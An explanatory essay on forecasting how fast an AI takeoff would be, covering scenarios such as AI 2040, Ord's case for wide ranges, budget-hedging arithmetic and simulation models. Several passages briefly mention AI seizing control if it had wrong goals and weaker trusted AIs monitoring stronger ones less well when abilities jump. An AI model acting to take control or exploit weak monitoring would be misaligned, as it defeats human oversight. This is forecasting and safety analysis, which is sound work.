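The AI Futures Project's next big scenario was *AI 2040*, which Hamamoto's *AI 2040 forecast explained* dates to 9 July 2026. The announcement of *AI 2040* calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes the scenario as a wish list in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

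*AI 2027* was therefore named for the most likely date, while *AI 2040* is named for a date it proposes that governments aim for. The announcement calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for" but doesn't give a probability that governments will follow it. Kokotajlo does have an estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it, which he has already changed, according to a Lawfare podcast description. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising another interview, also present the plan as a proposal and report his median for takeoff separately. Because his odds are separate from the scenario, he can revise them without rewriting it.

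*AI 2040* is also the kind of story the team had failed to write in 2025, one in which governments slow AI down for years and not just months. Readers quickly found things to dispute. One asked why the government never takes over the AI companies, given how unpopular they are and how much legal power it has. Another noticed a footnote saying that the world economy grows by "200x orders of magnitude" instead of 200-fold.

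The year 2030 in the new story could still cause the old confusion. According to the announcement, superintelligence would have arrived then without the governments' intervention, but the announcement doesn't specify whether 2030 is the authors' mode, their median or simply a convenient year for the plot.

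## The case for stating a range of outcomes

A story has to give takeoff one length, even when its writers think it could last anywhere from three months to seventy years. Some people therefore think the range itself should be the forecast. A commenter on the forum LessWrong made this argument in 2009, when Hanson and Yudkowsky were discussing a panel of AI academics that had reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". Among dozens of questions about how the panel had reached this view, the commenter asked how many such academics understood that a "default scenario" should not replace the full distribution over takeoff speeds. The commenter thought this held even when guarding against large losses from improbable outcomes at one end of the distribution would be "socially costly" if the default came true.

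For example, suppose the default forecast is a ten-year takeoff, but a one-month takeoff has a 5% chance. A precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage in the one-month case. Someone who plans only for the default would consider the $1 billion wasted. Over the whole distribution, the precaution prevents $5 billion of damage on average, five times its cost. There is still a 95% chance that it turns out to be unnecessary and whoever pushed for it looks foolish. The commenter added that other people's disapproval of a distribution counts against it only if views people disapprove of are more likely to be false.

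### Ord's argument about arrival dates

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made a fuller case in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* in March 2026. He writes about when transformative AI will arrive, not how fast takeoff will go. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because most plans need to produce results before AI reaches it.

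Ord first argues that informed people disagree too much for a narrow range to be reasonable. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thought AI that amounts to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who names a narrow range of years has to assume that equally informed people who disagree are very unlikely to see things more clearly, but Ord points out that between equals this happens half the time.

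Leading forecasters have wide distributions themselves. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI soon. In the distribution that Ord discusses, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years.

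Ord imagines explaining Kokotajlo's distribution to a clever policymaker, who eventually concludes that Ord has no idea when it will happen and that it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord thinks this undersells the distribution but is much better than saying "4 years", which almost everyone would take to mean between three and five.

Finally, Ord argues that plans should reflect the whole range. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. Someone who plans only for the next term, the most likely one, ignores 65% of the probability. Ord recommends hedging by putting somewhat more effort into early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared for it. He also wants people to keep starting projects that take years. A book needs about five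 years to have an effect, and he sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

### Which steps carry over to speed

Forecasters disagree widely about takeoff speed. Byrnes expects takeoff to take zero to two years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades. But they use different milestones, so both could be right about the same future. Anyone who uses this disagreement to decide how wide a range should be has to convert the estimates to the same milestones first.

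Ord's second step does not need that adjustment, because a single forecaster's range uses one pair of milestones. The takeoff forecast published with *AI 2027* had an 80% range even wider than Kokotajlo's range for arrival.

Uncertainty about dates also creates uncertainty about speed. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two reasons to expect a slower takeoff if AI arrives later. AI will probably automate the fastest feedback loop, software, before it automates chip production. And if improvements in AI are hard to find, AI will arrive later and progress afterwards will be slower. A hypothetical forecaster who thinks early and late arrival are equally likely might give a takeoff of under a year a 45% chance if AI arrives early and 15% if it arrives late, which makes 30% overall. To be sure of the speed, a forecaster would have to be sure of the date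 or think that the date made no difference.

The advice to hedge also applies to takeoff speed. People who hedge over when transformative AI will arrive can adjust as the years pass. If 2030 goes by without it, they can drop their plans for 2030. But an eight-month takeoff leaves hardly any time to adjust, so whatever a fast takeoff requires has to be ready when it starts. For example, if a treaty takes two years to negotiate and the median takeoff length is also two years, governments that start negotiating when takeoff begins have an even chance of finishing in time. Starting two years earlier would let them finish in time however fast takeoff goes.

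### Excuses, averages and vagueness

A politician could treat a wide range as permission to do nothing. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as usual because experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. In an interview recorded in July 2026, he extended the example to a town where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan, because a year is too short to build earthworks to divert the lava, but it should also start the earthworks in case there is time to finish them. In Ord's view, a minister who is told "we don't know" must prepare for every timeframe that experts find credible.

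He gives a similar answer to people who would rather wait for better evidence, which is that the uncertainty probably won't go away until events are upon us, when only blunt and ineffective responses will be left. This applies even more to takeoff speed, because nobody can measure it until a takeoff is under way.

These are good replies to someone who misuses a range, but they also show that a range isn't enough. The mayor can't decide how much to spend on buses and how much on earthworks from "between one year and fifty" alone. The mayor also needs to know how the probability is spread across those years.

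A more serious objection is that averaging forecasts into a wide range can lose good evidence. Ord thinks mixing the distributions of Kokotajlo, Erdil and a third expert, Ajeya Cotra, is a reasonable approach. He argues that experts from different fields have insights that no single person is well placed to judge, and in the interview he counted dismissing dissenting experts among the most common mistakes. One reader of his essay agreed with much of it but said that deferring to other experts barely changed their estimate of an even chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years.

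Averaging can lose information. If two forecasters both start at 50% for a fast takeoff, and each then finds separate evidence that favours it by 4 to 1, each will say 80%. Their average is also 80%, but their combined evidence favours a fast takeoff by 16 to 1, which makes 94%. The average is also wrong if one forecaster says 80% after studying good data and the other says 20% on a hunch. Ord's argument is strongest when nobody can show whose evidence is better. That is still largely the case for takeoff speed, since no forecast of it has yet been confirmed or refuted.

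Recent swings in opinion also favour wide ranges, because experts who change their minds so much within months should have had wider ranges to begin with. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and two months later called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". Wiblin had recorded a video about why many experts expected AGI later than they had a year before, but opinion was moving the other way by the time he published it.

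Evidence can also narrow a range. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues were confident enough to say that AI better than the best human research team would probably arrive during 2027. If early arrival and fast takeoff are correlated, this makes a fast takeoff more likely, but the evidence narrows the range of dates far more than the range of speeds.

Some people find a range useless. One reader told Ord that friends seemed to find "between 2030 and 2040" pathetically vague, and that most of them would not understand a distribution. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. A takeoff forecast can take the same form: "It could be over within a year, but it is as likely as not to last more than two." This gives two points from a distribution in words that a listener can follow without knowing statistics.

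### Dividing a budget

How much to hedge depends on the probabilities, on what is at stake in each case, and on how quickly extra spending stops helping. As an invented example, a government has a fixed budget for takeoff preparations. It gives a short takeoff a 30% chance and a long one 70%, and preparation for one is useless in the other. The benefit grows as the square root of spending, so doubling the benefit takes four times the money. If a share x of the budget goes to the short case, the expected benefit is

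V(x) = 0.3√x + 0.7√(1 − x)

At the best split, moving a little more money either way gains nothing. This happens when 0.3/√x = 0.7/√(1 − x), and therefore when

x / (1 − x) = (0.3 / 0.7)² = 9/49

So x is 9/58, or about 16%, and the other 84% goes to the long case.

| Share spent on a short takeoff | Benefit if takeoff is short | Benefit if takeoff is long | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
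| 16% | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 |

Spending everything on the more likely case is a mistake because the first money spent on a neglected case does the most good. Moving 1% of the budget from the long case to the short one gains 0.030 in expected benefit from the short case and loses less than 0.004 from the long one.

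The 16% figure assumes that returns grow with the square root of spending. If returns never diminished, the government should spend everything on the long case. If they diminished faster, as a logarithm does, the best split would match the probabilities, 30% and 70%. If a project is worthless until it is complete, as a bridge is, a small hedge may achieve nothing.

The answer also changes if preparation does more good in one case than in the other. Multiplying the benefit in the short case by m replaces 0.3 with 0.3m in the formula:

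| Value of preparing for a short takeoff, relative to a long one | Best share for the short case |
|---|---|
| Equal | 16% |
| 2 times | 42% |
| 3 times | 62% |
| 5 times | 82% |

The short case should get more than half of the money once m passes 7/3, even though it is still less likely than the long case. When the value is three times as high (m = 3), a government that spends everything on the long case gets 39% less than it would from the best split.

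It is easy to overestimate m, which measures how much preparation improves the outcome, not how bad the outcome would be. If a fast takeoff would end in disaster regardless of preparation, its m is zero.

Forethought estimates a quantity close to m, which it calls leverage, but for early versus late arrival of AI. AI is more likely to seize control if it arrives early, partly because takeoff would then be faster. The most promising safeguards use weaker, trusted AIs to monitor and train stronger ones, and these work less well when abilities jump. The early case therefore has more risk to remove, and fewer people are working on it. But a future in which humans keep control seems to be worth 30–50% more if AI research is fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because early automation makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. If a given effort removes three times as much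 risk in the early case, but the later future is worth 40% more, m is 3/1.4, or about 2.1. With the 30% probability from before, the best share would be 46%. Forethought calls its work a rough research note, so this kind of estimate is useful for seeing which considerations matter, but not for setting a budget to the nearest percent.

The calculation applies to a society as a whole. In the interview, Ord said that individuals don't need to hedge over every timeframe as long as somebody is working on each one. A 16% share could mean that one specialist in six works full-time on a short takeoff. The best choice for the next person depends on what the others are already doing. Ord thinks governments do far too little about early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may be betting on it rather than just hedging against it.

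### Several scenarios without odds

Some planners show a range of outcomes without assigning probabilities. They write contrasting scenarios, and people who use them check how their plans would fare in each. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, did this for AI between August 2024 and April 2025 and explains its method in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*.

The team first listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI. It kept nine that were as independent as possible and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One question is whether AI can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold, and another is whether one developer is at least a year ahead of all the others. The nine questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers.

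The team then looked at pairs and triplets of answers and threw out those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an all-out AI race between the American and Chinese governments in which AI can't automate AI research, because neither government would see enough reason to race. This rule removes 128 of the 512 combinations. The team grouped the rest into about ten storylines, drafted them year by year, and revised them with the help of 20 outside experts. The storylines fall into five groups: a plateau, an economy dominated by big AI companies, diplomacy, an arms race and a takeoff.

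The experts' comments and later events changed the set considerably. The arms race scenario originally ended in open conflict, and the team added a second ending in which the rivals settle into a long stand-off. After Chinese developers released competitive models that anyone could download, the team gave the takeoff scenario an ending with many developers around the world. Readers can therefore see that a takeoff needn't have just one winner, which is easy to miss in a single story.

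The set covers takeoff speed less well. One of the original 25 factors was a "discontinuous take-off", in which a leading developer goes from automating half of its AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. The team left it out of the final nine because it thought the main effect would be to make AI with the wrong goals more likely. The final nine do include whether one developer has a clear lead, so the method varies concentration systematically. But it doesn't produce pairs of futures that differ only in takeoff speed, which a government would need to see how its plans depend on speed.

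CFG considered giving its scenarios probabilities but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to appreciate each possibility, and the decisions that could lead there, without being told which was more probable. Readers can't estimate the probabilities by counting scenarios, because CFG left out any future in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy.

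### The climate dispute of 2001

Climate scientists have already argued about whether scenarios need probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions in the twenty-first century. The IPCC described scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts" and said it wasn't possible to assign them likelihoods.

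The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature*. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, Schneider (2001) argued that to combat global warming, people must first assess how likely it is. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, they argued that scientists should study every possible outcome instead of guessing which one was most probable.

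The IPCC (2007) later summarised the two positions. Schneider's side argues that if experts don't assign probabilities, policymakers will, without experts' techniques for controlling well-known biases. This happened almost immediately. In July 2001, climate modellers who needed probabilities for a warming projection treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely, because the IPCC hadn't given any odds.

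Critics of assigning probabilities argue that they can overstate how much anyone knows. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) calls uncertainty deep when decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how probable the inputs are, or how to value the results. It warns that people tend to believe whichever experts' odds suit their values, and that putting a number on an abstract guess makes it look like a fact.

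One method starts from a policy instead of a forecast. Analysts use a computer to generate thousands of futures, pick out those in which the policy does badly, and look for cheap ways to protect against them. They aim for a robust policy, which does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures. Finally, they work out how probable the bad cases would have to be for a different policy to be better.

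Both arguments apply to takeoff. Schneider's argument implies that if an author publishes a fast scenario, a slow one and a stalled one without odds, readers will give each a one-third chance. If the author then splits the slow scenario into two versions, the same readers will lower the chance of a fast takeoff to a quarter, even though nobody has learned anything new. Similarly, newspapers read the year in the title of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction.

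Takeoff also meets every part of the definition of deep uncertainty. Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how growth works, later forecasters disagree about the numbers to put into their models, and people disagree about how much risk is worth taking for the benefits of AI. The speed also depends partly on what governments decide. A forecast that gives a 30% chance of a takeoff of under a year isn't very helpful to a government if the figure includes a guess about what that government will do. A forecaster can instead state a separate probability for each policy, for example 40% if nobody intervenes and 10% if the leading countries agree to limit training.

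The budget example shows that planners can choose between budgets without agreeing on the odds. If the government divides its money equally, it gets a benefit of 0.71 whether takeoff is short or long. An equal split does better than spending everything on the long case if the chance of a short takeoff is above 29%, or above 12% if preparing for a short takeoff is worth three times as much. With that higher value, forecasters who put the chance at 15%, 30% and 60% could all prefer the equal split to spending everything on the long case. If the chance is 30%, the equal split also comes within 1% of the best possible result.

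Even this method requires judging whether the probability is above or below 12%. That is easier than estimating a full distribution, but a set of scenarios without probabilities doesn't help anyone do it. Lempert and colleagues accept that probabilities are probably more useful when there is little scope to hedge against several dangers at once. Some decisions about takeoff leave little scope for hedging, such as whether to stop a training run. If stopping a run would cost $1 billion, and letting it continue would cost $20 billion if it set off a fast takeoff, the government should stop it when the chance of it setting one off is above 5%, so it needs someone to estimate that chance.

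## How distributions of takeoff speed are made and what they say

Most published odds on takeoff speed come from simulations. A forecaster writes equations for how research produces better AI and how better AI speeds up research. Some inputs are uncertain, so the forecaster gives each a range instead of a single value. A computer draws one value from every range, calculates how long takeoff would last, and repeats this thousands of times. This method is called Monte Carlo simulation. If takeoff lasts less than a year in 260 of 1,000 runs, the forecaster reports a 26% chance of a takeoff that short. When the runs are sorted from shortest takeoff to longest, the 100th gives the 10th percentile and the 500th gives the median.

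### A model with one uncertain input

A very small model is enough to show why such forecasts come out so wide. Let r be the number of times software doubles in quality when the total amount of research ever done on it doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that it works twice as fast when the software is twice as good. For each doubling of software, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but the researchers are also twice as fast as they were one doubling earlier. Each doubling therefore takes

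2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If r is higher, the doublings get shorter, and if it is lower, they get longer. Suppose the first one takes a year:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 7.7 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 14 years |
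| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 years |

A forecaster who thinks the values 2, 1 and 0.7 are equally likely has a median of 10 years and a mean of about 22. Someone who hears only "ten years" will picture steady growth, but the forecaster gives that only a one-in-three chance. The forecaster also gives a one-in-three chance that takeoff takes less than four years, and a one-in-three chance that it takes more than fifty.

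If the first doubling takes three months, all these times are a quarter as long. Ten doublings then take ten months at r = 2, which is a foom, and 13 years at r = 0.7, which is gradual growth. Two people who agree about everything except how quickly new ideas get harder to find can therefore give very different forecasts.

The table also weakens Yudkowsky's argument that a gentle takeoff is possible only if r falls in a very narrow range. Exponential growth that goes on forever requires r to be exactly 1. But if takeoff ends after ten doublings and the first takes a year, any r between 0.7 and 1.1 gives a length of roughly 8 to 53 years. When r is above 1, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into a limited time (3.4 years at r = 2). Software can't improve forever, so the forecaster also has to estimate where it stops.

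How probability is spread across the range matters as much as the range's ends. If r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.7 and 2, the median time for ten doublings is about 5 years, half the median of the forecaster who used three values with the same extremes. The 10th percentile is 3.5 years and the 90th is 21.

### Davidson's model of 2023

Davidson's odds for a takeoff measured by cognitive tasks come from a larger model of this kind. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" it takes to train an AI that could do all cognitive tasks than one that could do 20% of them. Effective compute is the money spent on a training run, times the computing power each dollar buys, times the quality of the software. Davidson's best guess for the distance was 10,000 times as much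 effective compute, though anything from ten to 100 million times seemed plausible.

The estimated length of takeoff changed a lot as Davidson added detail:

| Version of the calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Humans do all the research, at a simple average pace | 8 years |
| Humans do all the research, with more realistic bottlenecks | 12 years |
| AI gradually takes over research and other work | 5 years |
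| Median of the simulation, with uncertain inputs | 3 years |

Setting every input to its best guess gives a takeoff of five years, but the median run takes three. One reason is that some combinations of inputs are impossible. If human-level AI needs only a little more effective compute than today's AI, the distance from 20% to 100% of tasks must also be small, and removing the impossible combinations shortens the typical distance. Another reason is that the simulation allows for the chance that AI research is much easier to automate than other work. A single run with central values can therefore be a poor estimate of a distribution's median.

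Davidson didn't simply adopt the simulation's results:

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |
| Davidson's own view | 0.3 years | 3 years | 20 years |

The median hardly changed, but the ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th rose from about 16 to about 67. Davidson made these adjustments by eye, mainly because the model left out some kinds of sudden jump, which would shorten takeoff, and delays in training and deploying AI, which would lengthen it.

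The model's median date for the end of this takeoff was 2043. AI Futures Project notes that computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and that the same model with newer data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The 2043 date was a large error, but we can't tell from it whether three years was a good estimate of the takeoff's length.

### An explosion in software alone

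Davidson and Tom Houlden later examined a narrower case for Forethought in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). They estimate how much AI progress better software could bring without more chips, starting when AI has fully automated AI research. They give about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years' worth of progress, at the recent pace, in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten years' worth in that time.

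These figures measure how much progress would happen in a year. To convert them into a takeoff length, a forecaster has to estimate how many years of ordinary progress separate automated research from superintelligence. If the gap is five years, the chance of reaching superintelligence within a year is between 20% and 60%. If it is fifteen, the chance is below 20%.

They also had to estimate how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They interviewed people about how much more efficient than the human brain an AI could become, then had others review the guesses. In the comments, one author accepted as "totally fair" the criticism that the true uncertainty about these limits is much wider than the range in their simulation. A wider range would make very large intelligence explosions more likely.

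### The AI Futures Model

The model that AI Futures Project published in December 2025 forecasts arrival dates and takeoff together, and divides AI progress into three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of an AI project's coding. In the second, it acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends when AI matches the taste of the best human researcher and the project no longer needs people for its research. In the third, AI improves itself, becoming superintelligent and then approaching the limits of intelligence.

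After the first stage, better coding helps less and less, because the project is short of chips on which to run experiments. The speed then depends mostly on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. To estimate this, the group combined three inputs:

- how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a median one does
- how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, judged by how fast AI has passed through the human range on other measures
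- how much harder it gets to find further improvements in software.

The result resembles the small model's. If only taste improves once AI does all the research, each doubling of AI's boost to research takes 20% longer than the last in the median case, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8. Under the same assumption, the doublings get shorter in 38% of runs. In 17% of all runs, they shrink at least as quickly as in the older model behind *AI 2027*, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, corresponding to an r of about 2.

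Takeoff can still be fairly fast in the other runs, because the project keeps getting more chips and coding still helps a little. The added chips also mean that a self-improvement loop that stalls can reach superintelligence later. The older model had no growth in computing power, so it gave more probability to very short and very long takeoffs.

Lifland and Kokotajlo each put their own inputs into the model and then adjusted the output. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance of going from full coding automation to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, which moved the median from above three years to below three years. His main reasons were that the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips, and that projects with plenty of AI labour could switch to research that needs less computing.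 Kokotajlo also moved some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones, and produced his final distribution by eye.

The links between inputs also depend on judgement. Among the runs where coding is automated in 2027, 35% have doublings that shrink faster than in the older model, about twice the share among all runs. The group built in part of this link by setting the simulation to pair fast progress in coding with fast progress in taste. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that early arrival goes with a fast takeoff. He pointed out that if AI arrives late, far more chips will be available, so takeoff might be extremely fast.

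### Odds without a simulation

A forecaster can also write down a distribution directly. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander measures from the point when AI can do 90% of knowledge work. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields within a year, 50% within four years and 75% within ten. For a more demanding endpoint, an AI that could produce a century's worth of technology in one year if it controlled enough labs and factories, his 25%, 50% and 75% points are 2, 10 and 50 years. He expects this to take longer because new technology usually grows out of people tinkering with the previous generation, which takes time to spread.

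The main forecasts look fairly similar side by side:

| Forecast | Clock starts when AI could | Clock stops when AI could | Under 1 year | Under 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's simulation, 2023 | do 20% of cognitive tasks | do all cognitive tasks | about 15% | just over 50% |
| Davidson's own view, 2023 | do 20% of cognitive tasks | do all cognitive tasks | 25% | 50% |
| AI Futures Model with Lifland's inputs, 2025 | do a project's coding | far exceed the best humans | 26% | 43% |
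| Lifland's own view, 2025 | do a project's coding | far exceed the best humans | 30% | 60% |
| Alexander | do 90% of knowledge work | outdo top geniuses in 90% of fields | 25% | 25–50% |

But the period Davidson measures ends roughly where Alexander's begins. Someone who accepted both estimates would expect the whole period, from 20% of tasks to the level beyond genius, to be much longer than either.

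### Surveys and panels

Surveys reach many more people but ask mostly about arrival dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, collected in October 2023. The previous survey, in 2022, had 738 respondents. AI Impacts ran both, and included a question about an "intelligence explosion". The question presented the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent in 2022 thought there was about an even chance that this argument was broadly correct.

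The 50% is the chance that the argument is correct, and the argument is only that a speed-up could happen. A researcher might find it completely correct and still expect chip shortages to prevent the speed-up. Reading the 50% as the chance of a fast takeoff therefore confuses possible with probable. The 2022 respondents also gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of matching them. That is a forecast of speed, but thirty years is too long a window to distinguish a foom from a gradual takeoff.

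Small changes in wording can greatly change forecasts, at least of arrival dates. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation only by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, since an occupation consists of tasks. AI Futures Project also says that answers differ greatly depending on whether people are asked for the probability of an event by a given year or for the year that goes with a given probability. Questions about takeoff length can also be worded both ways, so it would be wise to ask both and compare the answers.

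METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) includes a more precise question about speed. METR, which measures what AI can do, ran this pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. They surveyed 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. One question was how likely AI progress is to become more than three times as fast if AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Because the question specifies a starting condition and the size of the speed-up, people who disagree about when AI will meet that condition can still compare their answers about what happens next. Eighteen people are too few to represent a whole field, though.

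The institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel's fourth round of questions was designed to get forecasts about AI speeding up AI development. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts. These forecasts cover many subjects, but if takeoff speed follows the same pattern, a typical expert's distribution would have a standard deviation about 71% as large as the whole group's, because variance is the square of the standard deviation (√0.5 ≈ 0.71). Using a single expert's range would then leave out half of the variance.

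### Revisions during 2026

The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts three times in 2026, mostly changing arrival dates. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI had been improving at long coding tasks faster than they expected. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything also moved about a year and a half earlier. The only change to takeoff was a small adjustment to Kokotajlo's inputs, which made takeoff slightly faster.

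In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved the forecast arrival dates slightly earlier but made takeoff somewhat slower. The simulated AI had previously benefited from each software improvement immediately. In the new version, it had to train a new model first, which reduced the chance of a very short takeoff. The group also clarified that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention. Policymakers therefore shouldn't read them as unconditional odds.

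Brendan Halstead, who gave his own forecast for the first time in that update, adjusted the simulation using explicit rules. To allow for AI speeding up chip production, which the model leaves out, he gave each run a maximum takeoff length of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, with equal probability. To allow for unknown delays, he also gave each run a 25% chance of having a minimum of six months. The maximum alone halves the probability of a takeoff longer than five years and divides the probability of one longer than ten years by four. Because his rules are explicit, they are easier to criticise than a curve drawn by eye.

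The biggest change came in November. After METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by that date.

They responded in part by discarding every simulated run that didn't match the new estimate. In the remaining runs, the median arrival date for AI that outdoes the best human research team was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required the runs to match an estimate for May 2026, because the speed-up was growing more slowly at that point than in a typical remaining run. They also tried several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates in the second half of 2027 or in 2028.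 Most of the extrapolations ignored any further speed-up from automation, so they could give an arrival date but not the length of a takeoff.

Filtering is a sound way to update the inputs, but it takes the equations for granted. In an invented example, a forecaster is 80% confident in a model that gave the new evidence a 4% chance, and puts the other 20% on a rival model that gave it a 20% chance. The rival explains the evidence five times as well. Confidence in the first model should fall to

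(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 44%

A forecaster who only filters the first model's runs never makes this correction. The group looked for what had gone wrong in its model but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

The group's 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 also implies a minimum chance that one step of takeoff will be short. They expect AI to outdo the best human research team first, and it hadn't done so when they wrote. If both happen before 2028, they will be less than 14 months apart. The group's chance of such a short gap must therefore be at least 35–65%, and higher if the gap could also be short in futures where both happen later. This covers only part of takeoff, since superintelligence comes after both.

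### Doubts about the equations

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) also finds that step the least supported. In the AI Futures Model, getting from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts in every field takes only more AI research. People who expect slow progress often reject this because they think AI will have to collect data from other fields, and that faster AI research won't remove the wait. Tadepalli points out that METR measured only the automation of AI research, so its findings shouldn't change the mind of anyone who expects such a bottleneck. Mowshowitz, who accepts much of the group's reasoning, still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline.

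Running more simulations wouldn't settle this, because every run uses the same equations. A forecaster can instead give the objection its own probability. Suppose the chance of a takeoff under a year is 26% if the model is right but 5% if AI has to wait for outside data. Someone who thinks the model is 60% likely to be right should say

0.6 × 26% + 0.4 × 5% ≈ 18%

The 60% affects the result of this calculation the most, and it can't be obtained from a simulation. AI Futures Project says that only some of its inputs are based on data and the rest are "intuitive guesses". When the model came out, Kokotajlo expected little evidence about takeoff speed to emerge in the following year, and he thought disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than the exact values of the inputs.

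The forecasts aren't independent, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Kokotajlo and Lifland both commented on Davidson's 2023 report, and the November update used a small model of Davidson's as one of its methods. Alexander mostly defers to the group on arrival dates. The simulations also share gaps. Davidson's model has no separate input for training data, and the AI Futures Model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Lifland thought that modelling data properly would probably delay full coding automation a little. If data turns out to be the main bottleneck during takeoff as well, both simulations will have predicted too fast a takeoff for the same reason.

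## What detail does to a forecast's probability and to belief in it

Forecasts that share a gap support each other less than independent ones would, and the same is true of claims within a single forecast. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model conjunctive if the event needs several conditions at once, and disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough. If a takeoff requires five steps and each has an independent 80% chance, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If any one of three independent routes is enough and each has a 30% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%.

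Both results change if the claims depend on one another:

| | Independent | All succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Five required steps, 80% each | 33% | 80% |
| Three sufficient routes, 30% each | 66% | 30% |

Someone who wrongly assumes independence will therefore find a chain of steps too improbable and a set of routes too promising.

### Steps and routes in a takeoff

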